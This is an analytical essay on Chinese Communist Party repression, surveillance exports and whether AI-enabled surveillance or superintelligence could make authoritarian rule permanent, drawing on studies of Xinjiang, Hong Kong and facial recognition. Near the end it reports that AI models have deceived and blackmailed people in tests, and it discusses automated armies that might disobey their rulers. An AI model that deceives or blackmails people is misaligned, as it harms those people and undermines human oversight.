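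Demand therefore explains a large part of the trade, but politics affects who buys. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same bias in AI imports from the United States. Either Chinese promotion or buyers' fear of unrest could produce this pattern, but the timing suggests that buyers' fears are the likelier cause, since the Chinese government doesn't control when people in Uganda or Zambia protest. Chinese policy also supports the trade, because state banks have financed some purchases and police contracts at home gave the companies data and experience.

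*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, found that technology from Huawei was followed by more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. Governments that buy surveillance technology may have been planning to repress anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the technology caused. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials get into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had directed the work, which mainly benefited Uganda's president.

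Exports of more powerful AI could therefore make other autocrats harder to remove. That would be a serious harm, but a dictator who no longer feared his own people might not need to obey Beijing either. The exports would be stronger evidence for the external prediction if Chinese officials kept control of the systems they sold, for example through hidden access or the ability to switch them off. Buyers who depend on China to maintain today's equipment have given up some independence, but they are still far from being ruled by China.

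### Other governments that pursue exiles

More than a quarter of the world's governments have targeted critics abroad, and China is not the most violent of them. Saudi officials killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. The Congressional Research Service lists Iranian plots to kidnap or kill a dissident in New York, and two assassination plots against Sikhs in North America with alleged links to India's government. Assassination is much less prominent in the Chinese record, although the incidents in 2025 included a detention followed by a suspicious death (NewEurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*). Misuse of Interpol is common too. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite leaked documents showing that Interpol approved 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after introducing extra checks on them.

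China also loses its lead when incidents are counted per head. Tajikistan, with around 10 million people, accounts for 94 incidents in Freedom House's database, which makes its rate roughly 40 times China's. It would be better to compare incidents per emigrant, but Tajikistan's rate would probably still be higher. People don't generally take this as evidence that Tajikistan's president wants to control the world, so the same behaviour can't be strong evidence that Xi does, unless something else about China makes the difference.

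China stands out mostly for the range of its methods and its power over other governments. It can combine police visits, hackers, community associations, market access and diplomatic pressure, and it pursues fugitives through an official campaign with published results. Turkey and Russia have some of these tools, but fewer countries depend on their economies.

### What a stronger China might demand

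Kovrig told ICIJ that the Party's essence had not changed but its capabilities had: "They can do more, so they do more." If he is right, superintelligence would lead to more repression abroad. The growth in reported cases since Xi took power fits this view, but it could also be explained by a growing diaspora, the crackdowns in Xinjiang and Hong Kong that drove people into exile, and much closer attention from journalists.

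Comparing host countries is more informative, because China's power over them varies a lot. The Party gets more of what it wants where it has more power over the government. In Britain and the United States, Chinese agents worked covertly and some went to prison. Thailand, whose economy depends far more on China, handed over the 40 Uyghurs even though other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the handover had helped the country avoid retaliation. In Nepal, police have helped the Chinese authorities prevent protests.

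Superintelligence could put many more countries in Thailand's position. The evidence supports a fairly confident prediction that exiles would then have few safe places left, and a less confident one that foreign politicians, companies and universities would face heavy pressure over anything the Party considered its business. But in this case Beijing wanted Thailand to hand over 40 men who had fled China. It did not ask to run Thailand's courts or choose its government, so the case gives little support to the strongest external prediction, that the Party would rule other countries as it rules its own.

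## Does the repression come from insecurity or from an appetite for control?

Kovrig's remark that the Party's officials "can do more, so they do more" sums up the appetite explanation. The insecurity explanation is that the Party represses people because it fears losing power. People on both sides can find plenty in China's record that fits their view, so each explanation needs to be stated in a way that evidence could contradict.

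If insecurity drives repression, repression should rise and fall with the threats that leaders perceive, and concentrate on people who could organise against the Party. This explanation would be weaker if repression grew while the leaders privately thought their position was secure. If an appetite for control drives repression, repression should grow with the Party's money, staff and technology, whatever the threat. This explanation would be weaker if the Party left some part of life alone for years when it could have controlled it, or gave up a control that worked.

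Outsiders can count attacks and protests, but they can't observe how threatened leaders feel, and leaders who only wanted more power would also have good reason to warn of danger. Officials' private statements to one another are better evidence than their public ones, though even a secret speech may exaggerate a threat to make subordinates work harder.

### What the Party means by security

In April 2014 Xi announced the "comprehensive national security concept", which originally covered eleven kinds of security, including cultural security, and treated political security as the foundation of the rest. In *Internal Security & Grand Strategy*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, Greitens (2021) explains that when the Party talks about national security, it means its own security and its ability to govern Chinese society. She argues that protecting the Party at home is one of the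 main ends of China's grand strategy, whereas Western scholars usually treat domestic politics as something that helps or hinders a state's aims abroad.

Xi also described a more dangerous world than his predecessor had. In November 2012 Hu Jintao said that the balance of international forces was shifting in favour of peace. By spring 2014 Xi was saying that China faced the most complicated internal and external conditions in its history, and that threats at home and abroad could trigger one another. Party leaders had often assumed that economic growth would calm places such as Tibet and Xinjiang. Under Xi, they increasingly put security first.

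The leadership acted on these ideas by setting up a Central National Security Commission under Xi, approving the country's first written national security strategy in January 2015, and having the legislature pass nearly twenty security laws. Xi also replaced almost all the senior officials who ran the police and courts. Leaders who only wanted an excuse to give foreigners would hardly have needed to reorganise so much of the state. But the reorganisation also gave Xi more power, as the appetite explanation would predict. The 2015 strategy might help show how worried the leaders were, but the Party has never published it.

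Xi's approach relies heavily on "prevention and control", a phrase Chinese officials use for both epidemics and crime. In 2019 the police minister, Zhao Kezhi, told police chiefs to put preventing political risks first. This reasoning underlies preventive repression like that seen in Xinjiang. Greitens points out that it leads officials to "treat" citizens who have shown no symptoms, because the state thinks they are susceptible to the wrong ideas.

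Preventive repression makes the insecurity explanation harder to test. If a region is calm, officials can conclude either that its people were harmless or that the controls worked. An official who relaxes controls and turns out to be wrong will probably be punished. So repression may continue for years after the last attack, even if fear is the only motive.

People often cite spending on internal security as a sign of fear. China's published budget for 2011 assigned about 624 billion yuan to domestic security and 601 billion to the armed forces, which suggests the government was at least as worried about its own people as about foreign armies. However, the domestic figure includes ordinary policing, courts and prisons, which a country of 1.3 billion people would need under any government. Security spending also increases a government's capacity to control people, whether or not fear motivates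 it. Xinjiang's security spending nearly doubled in 2017, by Zenz's calculations, but we would expect that under either explanation in a year of mass internment.

### Why did policy in Xinjiang change in 2017?

The best-studied case is the shift to mass internment in Xinjiang. It came after reported violence had fallen, when public security officials had been saying for some time that their existing strategy was working. If the Party had only been reacting to attacks, we would expect it to have acted two or three years earlier.

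Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020), in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, argue that events abroad probably triggered the change. Between 2014 and 2016, police in the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia arrested Uyghurs with links to militants, and some Uyghurs fought alongside armed groups in the Middle East. Estimates of their number vary widely, up to 5,000. Leaders of groups affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Islamic State also spoke of attacking China. On this account, the Party feared that militancy would spread back into Xinjiang, and its new security concept had made it unusually sensitive to links between foreign and domestic threats.

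In *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang*, a shorter version of their argument, Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020) put the contacts between 2014 and 2016 at a dozen or so individual cases and call the threat "likely at a very low level to begin with". They also accept that Beijing uses talk of terrorism to deflect criticism. But they argue that the leaders were also afraid, and that authoritarian governments often misjudge threats because they have trouble getting good information.

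Officials' estimates of how many people were at risk did rise sharply. In *The Spectre of Insecurity*, James Leibold traces this rise through official Chinese sources. In 2014 officials in the city of Turpan picked out 3,152 people for re-education and soon declared 3,087 of them transformed. Officials in Yining county did much the same with 2,435 people. Those selected made up about 1 per cent of the Uyghur population in each place, and their re-education consisted largely of individual sessions outside the farming season. But in early 2015 a senior justice official in Xinjiang claimed that extremist thinking had infected 30 per cent of people in the region's southern villages. A sociologist in Urumqi put the share at 20 per cent the following year.

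These figures are hard to take seriously as measurements, since officials treated beards and abstaining from alcohol as warning signs. They are better evidence of what officials believed, or thought it wise to say. If officials believed that a fifth or more of villagers were infected, insecurity can explain why the campaign grew while violence fell.

Leibold thinks China's leaders feared more than terrorism. He attributes the campaign to "irrational fears of instability and dismemberment", meaning that leaders worried about losing control of the borderlands and thought China might break up as the Soviet Union had. Many had concluded from the riots in Tibet in 2008 and Urumqi in 2009 that accommodating minorities had failed. Some officials and academics wanted to merge China's peoples into a single national identity instead, and Xi was sympathetic. After further attacks, including the killing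 of fifty Han miners in September 2015, he replaced Xinjiang's Party secretary with Chen Quanguo.

On 14 February 2017, three Uyghurs killed five civilians with knives near Hotan. Soon afterwards, Xinjiang's justice department ordered re-education centres to be built across the south of the region, and Chen attended a national security meeting in Beijing, where Leibold thinks Xi probably approved the plan. This sequence is consistent with a leadership acting out of fear, but an attack that killed five people can't explain the detention of a million, and officials may have had the plan ready beforehand.

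Robertson (2020), in *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?*, objects that Greitens and colleagues hold their own theory to a lower standard than its rivals. They don't treat Chen as the main cause of the campaign because outsiders can't see how the leadership made the decision, but Robertson points out that this applies equally to fear of terrorism. He also questions their evidence that Xi feared attacks from abroad. They quote Xi's warning about fighters trained in Syria and Afghanistan, but Xi gave the speeches in April and May 2014, before most of the foreign contacts that supposedly alarmed him. The speeches could explain a campaign that began at any time from 2014, so something else must explain why it began nearly three years later.

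Robertson's other main objection is that the theory leaves out evidence that officials destroyed mosques and graves, removed the Uyghur language from schools and encouraged Uyghur women to marry Han men. We would expect to see many of the same things from preventive repression as from an attempt to destroy the Uyghurs as a people. He adds that the Party has used similar methods in Tibet and against Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, without any terrorism to fear.

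The Falun Gong case damages the counterterrorism theory, but it is less of a problem for the broader theory that repression comes from insecurity. The Party banned the movement in July 1999, three months after some 10,000 followers had gathered outside the leadership's compound in Beijing. The gathering was peaceful, but it showed that the movement could organise on a large scale without the police noticing. A government afraid of losing power could easily find that alarming.

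According to LSE's *Book Review* (2021) of *The War on the Uyghurs*, its author, the anthropologist Sean Roberts, sees China's relationship with Xinjiang as colonial. Colonial governments elsewhere have destroyed native cultures because they wanted the land or believed their own culture superior. Those motives could explain the repression without fear or a general appetite for control. If this is the main cause in Xinjiang, the campaign is weaker evidence of how the Party would treat the Han majority, whatever the technology.

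Fear of terrorism was probably one cause of the 2017 change, but the evidence doesn't show how much it mattered. The broader fear Leibold describes explains more of what officials did, including the attacks on language and religion. But it is also much harder to distinguish from a wish to assimilate the Uyghurs regardless of any danger.

### Control where no organised threat is visible

The strongest evidence for an appetite for control is that the Party controls people who show no sign of organising against it. The one-child policy, which began around 1980, let officials monitor pregnancies and force women to have abortions for over three decades. In August 2021, regulators limited under-18s to one hour of online gaming a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

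Such rules show how much of private life the Party considers its business, but the motive need not be control for its own sake. The leaders who introduced the one-child policy thought a growing population would keep China poor, and the gaming limits were a response to worries about addiction that many Chinese parents shared. Both policies seem to come from paternalism, which doesn't fit very well under either insecurity or an appetite for control. South Korea, a democracy, also barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 until the end of 2021. The Party differs from most governments in how few people can stop it once it has decided what is good for its citizens.

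The Party's treatment of religion is better evidence. Between 2014 and 2016, officials in Zhejiang province removed crosses from more than a thousand churches, many of which had registered with the state and accepted its supervision. A government that feared only organised opposition should have left the registered churches alone. However, Greitens (2021), in *China's Approach to National Security under Xi Jinping*, a talk at Harvard, describes a long-standing belief in the Party that religion can carry foreign influence and bring down single-party rule. This belief draws partly on the role of a Polish pope in the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Leaders with that history in mind might see even a registered church as a risk.

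The Party also suppresses small groups with modest aims. In 2015 police detained five feminists who planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. In 2021 the messaging service WeChat deleted the accounts of dozens of LGBT student groups. Neither the feminists nor the student groups could have threatened the government directly, but both connected people across campuses or cities. Chinese censors also watch for this capacity for collective action.

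### Four episodes

Long periods and sudden reversals are more informative than single acts of repression, because the two explanations sometimes predict different timing.

In the 1980s the Party gave up a great deal of control. It dissolved the people's communes, which had managed villagers' work and much of their daily life, and allowed mosques, temples and churches to reopen. It tolerated books and debates that would have been dangerous a decade earlier. The Mao-era state had controlled private life with very little technology, so a Party that always took as much control as it could would have kept the communes and the restrictions. Defenders of the appetite explanation can reply that the communes had made China poor and that a richer state could control more in the long run. This is reasonable, but it means the Party will give up control for other goals.

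Insecurity fits the decade fairly well but not perfectly. Leaders who had lived through the Cultural Revolution had reason to think Maoist upheaval was the greater danger, and hoped prosperity would win back public support. They imprisoned the democracy campaigner Wei Jingsheng in 1979 and forced out the reformist Party leader Hu Yaobang after student protests in 1986 and 1987. In 1989, when protesters filled Tiananmen Square and much of central Beijing, the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, and years of tighter political control followed. But the one-child policy became harsher during the decade, even though other controls were generally relaxed.

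The tightening since 2012 is a much less useful test. Under Xi the Party has warned officials against Western ideas such as judicial independence, detained or questioned about 300 lawyers and activists in a 2015 sweep, and restricted foreign charities. The state also became richer over these years and acquired far better surveillance technology, so an appetite for control could explain the tightening. But Xi had also come to see the threat as more serious, so insecurity could explain it too. Because the state's resources, its view of the threat and its leader all changed at once, we can't tell from this period which mattered most.

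In Hong Kong, the timing of the repression suggests insecurity more than an appetite for control. Beijing had been able to add national laws to the city's legal system since Britain handed over the city in 1997. Yet when about half a million people marched against a security bill in 2003, the city's government withdrew it, and Beijing did not impose its own for another 17 years. In June 2019, huge crowds protested against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Some of the later protests turned violent, and in November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. Beijing imposed its national security law in June 2020.

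The appetite explanation does not easily explain why Beijing waited so long to crack down on Hong Kong. But Beijing was already increasing its pressure on the city before 2019, for instance by barring some elected legislators from office in 2016, so appetite may have played some part. The later crackdown also went well beyond restoring order. In 2021, when the streets were already quiet, Beijing rewrote the electoral rules to exclude opponents, and police pressure forced the newspaper *Apple Daily* to close. In 2024 a court jailed 45 democrats for their part in an unofficial primary election. A government that wanted control for its own sake would behave like this once it had the opportunity, but so would one that was frightened by the 2019 protests and determined to prevent a repeat.

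China's zero-Covid policy gave the state extensive power over people's movement. A health code on each person's phone determined whether they could enter a shop or board a train, and lockdowns confined millions to their homes. Officials also used the codes for political ends. In June 2022 the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes, which barred people from public places, to 1,317 bank customers, some of whom had planned to protest about frozen savings. After a public outcry, the authorities disciplined five officials.

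That November a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for delaying the rescue. Protests spread to universities and several large cities, and some people in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid rules. Within days it closed the national app that recorded where people had travelled.

The Party gave up zero-COVID readily after the protests of November 2022, which suggests that it doesn't keep every control it can. But the protests were only one reason for the reversal. The government had begun to loosen the rules two weeks before the Urumqi fire that set off the protests. The policy was also expensive, and it no longer worked, at least for its official purpose, because the Omicron variant was spreading despite the lockdowns.

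The simplest version of the insecurity explanation doesn't fully fit either, because the restrictions fell as the threat to the Party rose. Insecurity can account for this if leaders thought a concession would be safer than a crackdown. In fact they did both, as police also traced protesters through their phones and detained some of them. But if insecurity can explain either repression or concession, the explanation is hard to disprove.

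### Why shocking evidence may prove little

The terrible facts about Xinjiang do less to settle the question of motive than one might expect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

*odds on appetite afterwards = odds on appetite beforehand × (probability of the evidence if appetite is right ÷ its probability if insecurity is right)*

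Suppose someone thinks insecurity and an appetite for control are equally likely explanations. The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity it assumes that one of the two explanations is right. The person then learns that the government has interned a million members of a minority after a series of attacks. A government with an appetite for control would very probably do this, say with a probability of 0.95, but so would a frightened government, say with a probability of 0.90. The first probability is about 1.06 times the second, so the probability that the government has an appetite for control rises from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent.

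Now suppose they learn instead that the government has banned a harmless hobby, without imprisoning anyone, and that as far as anyone can tell no leader considered the hobby dangerous. They give this a probability of 0.2 under insecurity and 0.6 under appetite. The ratio is 3, so the probability of appetite rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

Evidence shocks us when it is far from what we expect of a decent government, so shocking evidence distinguishes very well between a government that is willing to carry out mass repression and one that isn't. If a willing government had a 0.90 probability of building the camps in Xinjiang and an unwilling one only 0.01, learning of the camps would take someone from even odds to 99 per cent confidence that the government was willing. Race proponents are right to treat Xinjiang as decisive on that question. But insecurity and an appetite for control, as explanations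 of motive, both already assume a willing government, so more proof of that willingness can hardly help us choose between them.

More evidence of the same kind helps only slowly. Ten facts, each with a probability of 0.95 if the motive is appetite and 0.90 if it is insecurity, would raise the probability of appetite from 50 to about 63 per cent, but only if the facts were independent. The leaked lists, manuals and photographs from Xinjiang mostly describe one campaign, so they are much weaker evidence of motive than ten separate facts would be.

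Scholars have read China's doctrine of preventive counterterrorism in opposite ways. Greitens and colleagues treat it as a sign of what the Party fears, whereas New Lines Institute finds that it shows the full scope of the Party's "ambition". Both readings are plausible, which suggests that an insecure Party would be about as likely to adopt the doctrine as one with an appetite for control.

### Fear without a limit

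A defender of the appetite explanation can accept nearly all the evidence of fear and still reach the same forecast. A government that treats every group it doesn't control as a potential threat will want to control every group. It would then behave much like a government that wanted control for its own sake, and would always have a reason to extend its control.

The Party sometimes acts this way. In November 2024 tens of thousands of students in Zhengzhou cycled through the night to the nearby city of Kaifeng, many to eat soup dumplings. Local officials had at first encouraged the rides as good for tourism. When the crowds grew, police closed cycle lanes and some universities restricted students from leaving campus. The crowds were blocking a major road, so traffic alone could justify some of these restrictions. But officials may well have also seen a large number of young people acting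 together without permission, two years after the Covid protests.

Greitens provides some of the best support for this reply, although she emphasises insecurity. Someone at her Harvard talk asked why a party that had ruled for 70 years, with high approval in polls, still felt so insecure. She answered that in the Party's own account, risks increase as China moves closer to the centre of the world stage, so that "with greater power actually comes greater insecurity". She added that Xi seems to have an unusually low tolerance for risk, but said she couldn't fully explain it and called part of her answer speculation.

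A government's fear of unrest can also lead it to cause unrest. Leibold borrows this idea from Sun Liping, a Chinese sociologist who supervised Xi's doctorate. In Sun's account, leaders who imagine instability respond with surveillance and policing, which alienate people and produce real instability. LSE notes that Roberts calls Uyghur militancy a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the state's response to a small threat gave Uyghurs more reason to resist. A government caught in this cycle could keep adding controls indefinitely without wanting them for their own sake.

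This changes the invented numbers. A ban on a harmless hobby had a probability of only 0.2 under insecurity because the leaders saw no danger in the hobby. If they see some danger in almost any independent activity, the probability might be 0.5. The probability under appetite is still 0.6, so the ban would raise the probability of appetite from 50 to only 55 per cent. We would then learn little more from such bans, which seemed the most informative evidence, than we did from the camps.

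But the insecurity explanation becomes harder to test as the definition of fear broadens. If its defenders attribute every act of control to fear, and every relaxation to leaders feeling safer or thinking it prudent, no evidence could count against it. The appetite explanation can become just as untestable if its defenders explain every relaxation as a way to gain more control later.

Some of what looks like a limitless appetite for control may also come from officials rather than leaders. Leibold points out that the Party rewards officials in regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet for keeping order, which encourages them to adopt increasingly intrusive methods. Chen won a seat on the Politburo, the Party's top council of about 25 people, in 2017. If officials' careers depend on preventing trouble and they gain little by leaving people alone, controls will multiply even when no leader has decided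 how much control is enough.

The episodes in which the Party relaxed are therefore more useful than further examples of repression. The Party has several times given up control or declined to take it, which counts against the strict version of the appetite explanation. But these episodes don't show what its leaders would do if they no longer feared anyone, because the Party has never been in that position. Both explanations predict that while the Party still feels threatened, it would use better AI to watch and restrain people in China. They differ mainly over what it would do if superintelligence removed that fear.

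## Does digital surveillance make authoritarian rule last longer?

The Party's leaders would stop fearing for their power only if they believed nobody could take it from them. The permanence prediction is that superintelligence would put them in that position. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers have measured how today's surveillance affects protests and arrests. They have had less success measuring how it affects the survival of governments.

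### How dictatorships end

Authoritarian regimes can fall when soldiers seize power, the ruling group splits, crowds force the government out, a leader dies without an agreed successor, or a foreign army invades. Surveillance is much more useful against some of these dangers than others. Cameras can help police find protest organisers, but they can't stop a leader from dying of old age or win a war.

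Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, counted how authoritarian regimes fell. Of the 198 that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third fell to coups and 16 per cent to protests. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for only 9 per cent and protests for 23 per cent, the same share as elections. They conclude that protest is now the main threat to dictators. But protests' share rose mostly because coups became rarer. Among regimes that fell by means other than a coup, protests brought down about a quarter in both periods.

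A leader can also lose power while his regime survives. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) write that insiders are responsible for most removals of authoritarian leaders. They criticize research on digital repression for looking mostly at the public. In the 1980s, senior figures in the Party pushed out three of its leaders, Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, and the Party went on ruling. Surveillance can help a leader watch his colleagues, but he relies on some of them to run it.

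### What facial recognition does to unrest

The best evidence on protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of these contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI.

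Police bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases there rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the following quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

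Police buy facial recognition where unrest is common, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make it look useless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether it would also break out in a given prefecture. Police can't control the weather, so the researchers could check whether the same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

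A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone didn't reduce it, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The lack of effect from other public bodies' AI makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run places having both more technology and less unrest.

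The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no effect to about a half. Only 25% of the recorded incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, but the results were similar for each type. In three-month periods with average weather, the combination of more AI and more cameras was associated with more unrest, presumably because police had bought them in expectation of trouble. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the technology dampens the response to a trigger, but it doesn't show how much the technology reduced unrest overall. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

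They do think the relationship could sustain itself. Two years after their first contract with police in a prefecture that had recently seen unrest, AI companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers. A government that buys AI to control protest may therefore help produce better AI, which it can then buy.

### Arrests in place of welfare

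Police can also prevent protests by arresting the people who would organise them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that people hide their opposition to dictators for fear of punishment. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from the mildly discontented can try to keep everyone content with public spending. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, locking them up costs less than trying to satisfy everyone. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less generous welfare.

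He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that China introduced in stages. The first stage connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Counties that had completed this stage by 2005 then spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the estimation method. Their welfare spending also grew more slowly than that of other counties.

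A later stage added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts. Known detentions of political activists there nearly doubled, rising by roughly 0.1 per county per year compared with an average of 0.13. These numbers are small because they come from lists compiled by human rights groups, which must miss many cases. Xu's evidence on public services is less convincing than his evidence on arrests. The pilot counties had fewer hospital beds than expected, but they also had smaller grain and cotton harvests, which could mean they were urbanizing faster.

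By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have detained most of the activists, or that people had learned to hide from the system. Which explanation is correct matters a great deal for the permanence prediction, but his data can't show which it is. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) argues that governments and their opponents each act on what they expect the other to do, so studying the technology's effect on one side alone is misleading.

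Surveillance may also discourage people whom the police never arrest. In a talk on later research, Xu (2022) reported that experiments and a national survey in China showed that surveillance deters political participation. He thinks digital surveillance can spread quickly because people find it unintrusive. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025) uses two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to study the theory that reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether people know the state intends it for control. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, also by Chen and Zhan, argues that surveillance makes people more obedient in everyday life but that the effect fades as they get used to it. If so, a study of the first few years would overstate the long-run effect.

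### From less protest to longer rule

A government can have fewer protests without lasting longer. Researchers have to compare countries to study directly how long governments last, because no Chinese county can overthrow the Party by itself.

Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices, including internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. They followed changes within each dictatorship from 2001 to 2017. When digital repression increased, the risk of protest fell. Governments also used more torture and imprisonment, so digital repression seems to have supplemented physical repression. In Cambodia, the government responded to protests over a fraudulent election in 2013 by temporarily blocking Facebook and creating a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government also used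 brute force, so it is hard to tell how much the digital measures contributed.

The results on survival are much weaker. Dictatorships with more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a real effect, because few regimes fall in any 17-year period and experts' ratings are a rough measure.

The same three researchers also found, according to Democracy Digest, that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since. Digital tools spread at the same time, but this could be a coincidence. Many weak dictatorships had already collapsed by the end of the Cold War, so those that remained were probably sturdier. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a proposed framework for research on digital dictatorship, says that the field still needs more comparative studies and case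 studies.

Even if surveillance stopped protests from ever toppling a dictatorship, it might prolong its rule less than expected. Suppose a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 25 years on average, and that protests cause 23 per cent of falls. If surveillance prevented all the falls caused by protest and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would drop to about 3.1 per cent and the regime would last about 32 years on average. The gain might be greater in China, where the Party faces no competitive elections and the army has never overthrown it. It might be smaller if discontent that people could not express in protests spread within the Party instead.

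East Germany shows that surveillance alone is not enough to keep an authoritarian government in power. Its secret police, the Stasi, had one of the densest networks of officers and informers in history. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The communist government lost power within months. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but Soviet troops would no longer rescue the government, and its own officials were unwilling to order a massacre.

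### The people behind the cameras

China's system still relies heavily on people too. Minxin Pei, who has written a book on Chinese surveillance, told China Leadership Monitor that "the backbone of the system actually is labor and organization". Pei says that technology has many blind spots, so local officials and informants have to do most of the tracking of "key individuals", who include repeat petitioners and former soldiers. He made a similar case to Cheung (2024), saying that the Party's control depends more on its human resources than on facial recognition and satellite tracking.

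China has surprisingly few professional secret police. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei estimates that the country has about two million uniformed police but only around 100,000 domestic security agents. The Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers in a far smaller country. At the same ratio to population, China would have 8.4 million agents. The Party manages with fewer because it can call on ordinary officials, Party members and informants, and because the police concentrate on priority targets.

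This is compatible with the finding that police forces that buy AI hire fewer officers. Facial recognition seems to save some labour, but the system still needs many people, as the huge workforce in Xinjiang also suggests. Pei's account is less useful for predicting what superintelligence could do, because many of the tasks he describes are asking questions, comparing answers and updating files, which capable AI might do better than bored officials.

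### If machines replaced police and soldiers

Amodei thinks autocrats are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". In May 1989 the commander of China's 38th Group Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and in Xinjiang a county Party secretary released thousands of detainees against his superiors' wishes. The commander's refusal didn't save the protesters, because the Party found other officers willing to act. But rulers who give such an order can't be sure how many officers will refuse, which gives them a reason to negotiate or hold back.

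Obedient machines would remove this limit, along with the bargaining power of police and soldiers, whom rulers have to pay and keep loyal. Amodei imagines drones that follow every citizen, and AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions. The public would have no comparable AI to defend itself with. A popular revolt would then probably be hopeless, however many people wanted one. None of the studies of facial recognition tests this argument, because every government they cover depended on human police.

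The rulers might still be in danger from one another. Coup plotters today have to win over or paralyse many military units. If a handful of people could command an automated army, a plotter might only need to capture the means of giving it orders. Amodei worries about this in democracies, where he fears there would be too few "fingers on the button". Such concentrated control would also make a sudden takeover inside the Party easier to carry out, although surveillance would make it harder to plan.

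A leader could try to solve this by having the machines obey only him, like the robotic army Aschenbrenner describes, but his colleagues would have good reason to remove him before the system was ready. Succession would also remain a problem. Xi was born in 1953, and someone would have to take over the system when he died or became too ill to use it. An heir with access might not want to wait, and a leader who named no heir would leave his officials to fight over it. The Party might survive such a struggle, as it has survived others, but one family or faction might also end up controlling it.

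Xu suggests, as an idea for future research, that digital surveillance could lower the risk of a military takeover, because a ruler who can stop protests early relies less on soldiers. This seems plausible for a ruler who still has an ordinary army and needs it less often, but it has little bearing on a state whose army consists of software and robots.

The AI might not obey anyone. Amodei writes that training a model to follow instructions is "more an art than a science", and that models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would trade the risk of mutiny for the risk that the AI disobeys. When an army mutinies, some units usually stay loyal, but thousands of copies of one model could all fail in the same way at once. A government could use several different models or keep some human troops, but it would then lose some of the security it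 wanted from automation.

Foreign enemies are another danger to the Party. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Even if the Party were protected from its own people, it would still have to protect its AI from sabotage by states with systems as good or better. This is one reason permanent rule in China would be easier if the Party also had a large lead in AI, or if the leading powers agreed to leave one another alone.

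### The problem of censored data

Some scholars doubt that AI would give dictators good information. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that it could reinforce dictators' delusions. The political scientist Eddie Yang similarly argues that repression spoils the data AI needs to be an effective tool of repression.

The argument starts from the fact that AI learns about a society from records. In a dictatorship, censors delete some of what people write, and people leave much else unwritten out of fear. Officials exaggerate their successes to please their superiors. Software trained on such records may misclassify silent people as content. If leaders respond by tightening controls, people hide more, and the next set of records is less accurate. Xu thinks surveillance gives dictators better information, but accepts that the resulting arrests could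 make people hide their views more in the long run.

Engineers also need examples of disloyal people to train software to recognise them, but police files mostly contain people whom officers suspected. In Xinjiang, officials interned people because of the decade they were born in. A system trained on those decisions would pick out people for the same reason, only faster, and the new suspects would seem to confirm that the rule was right.

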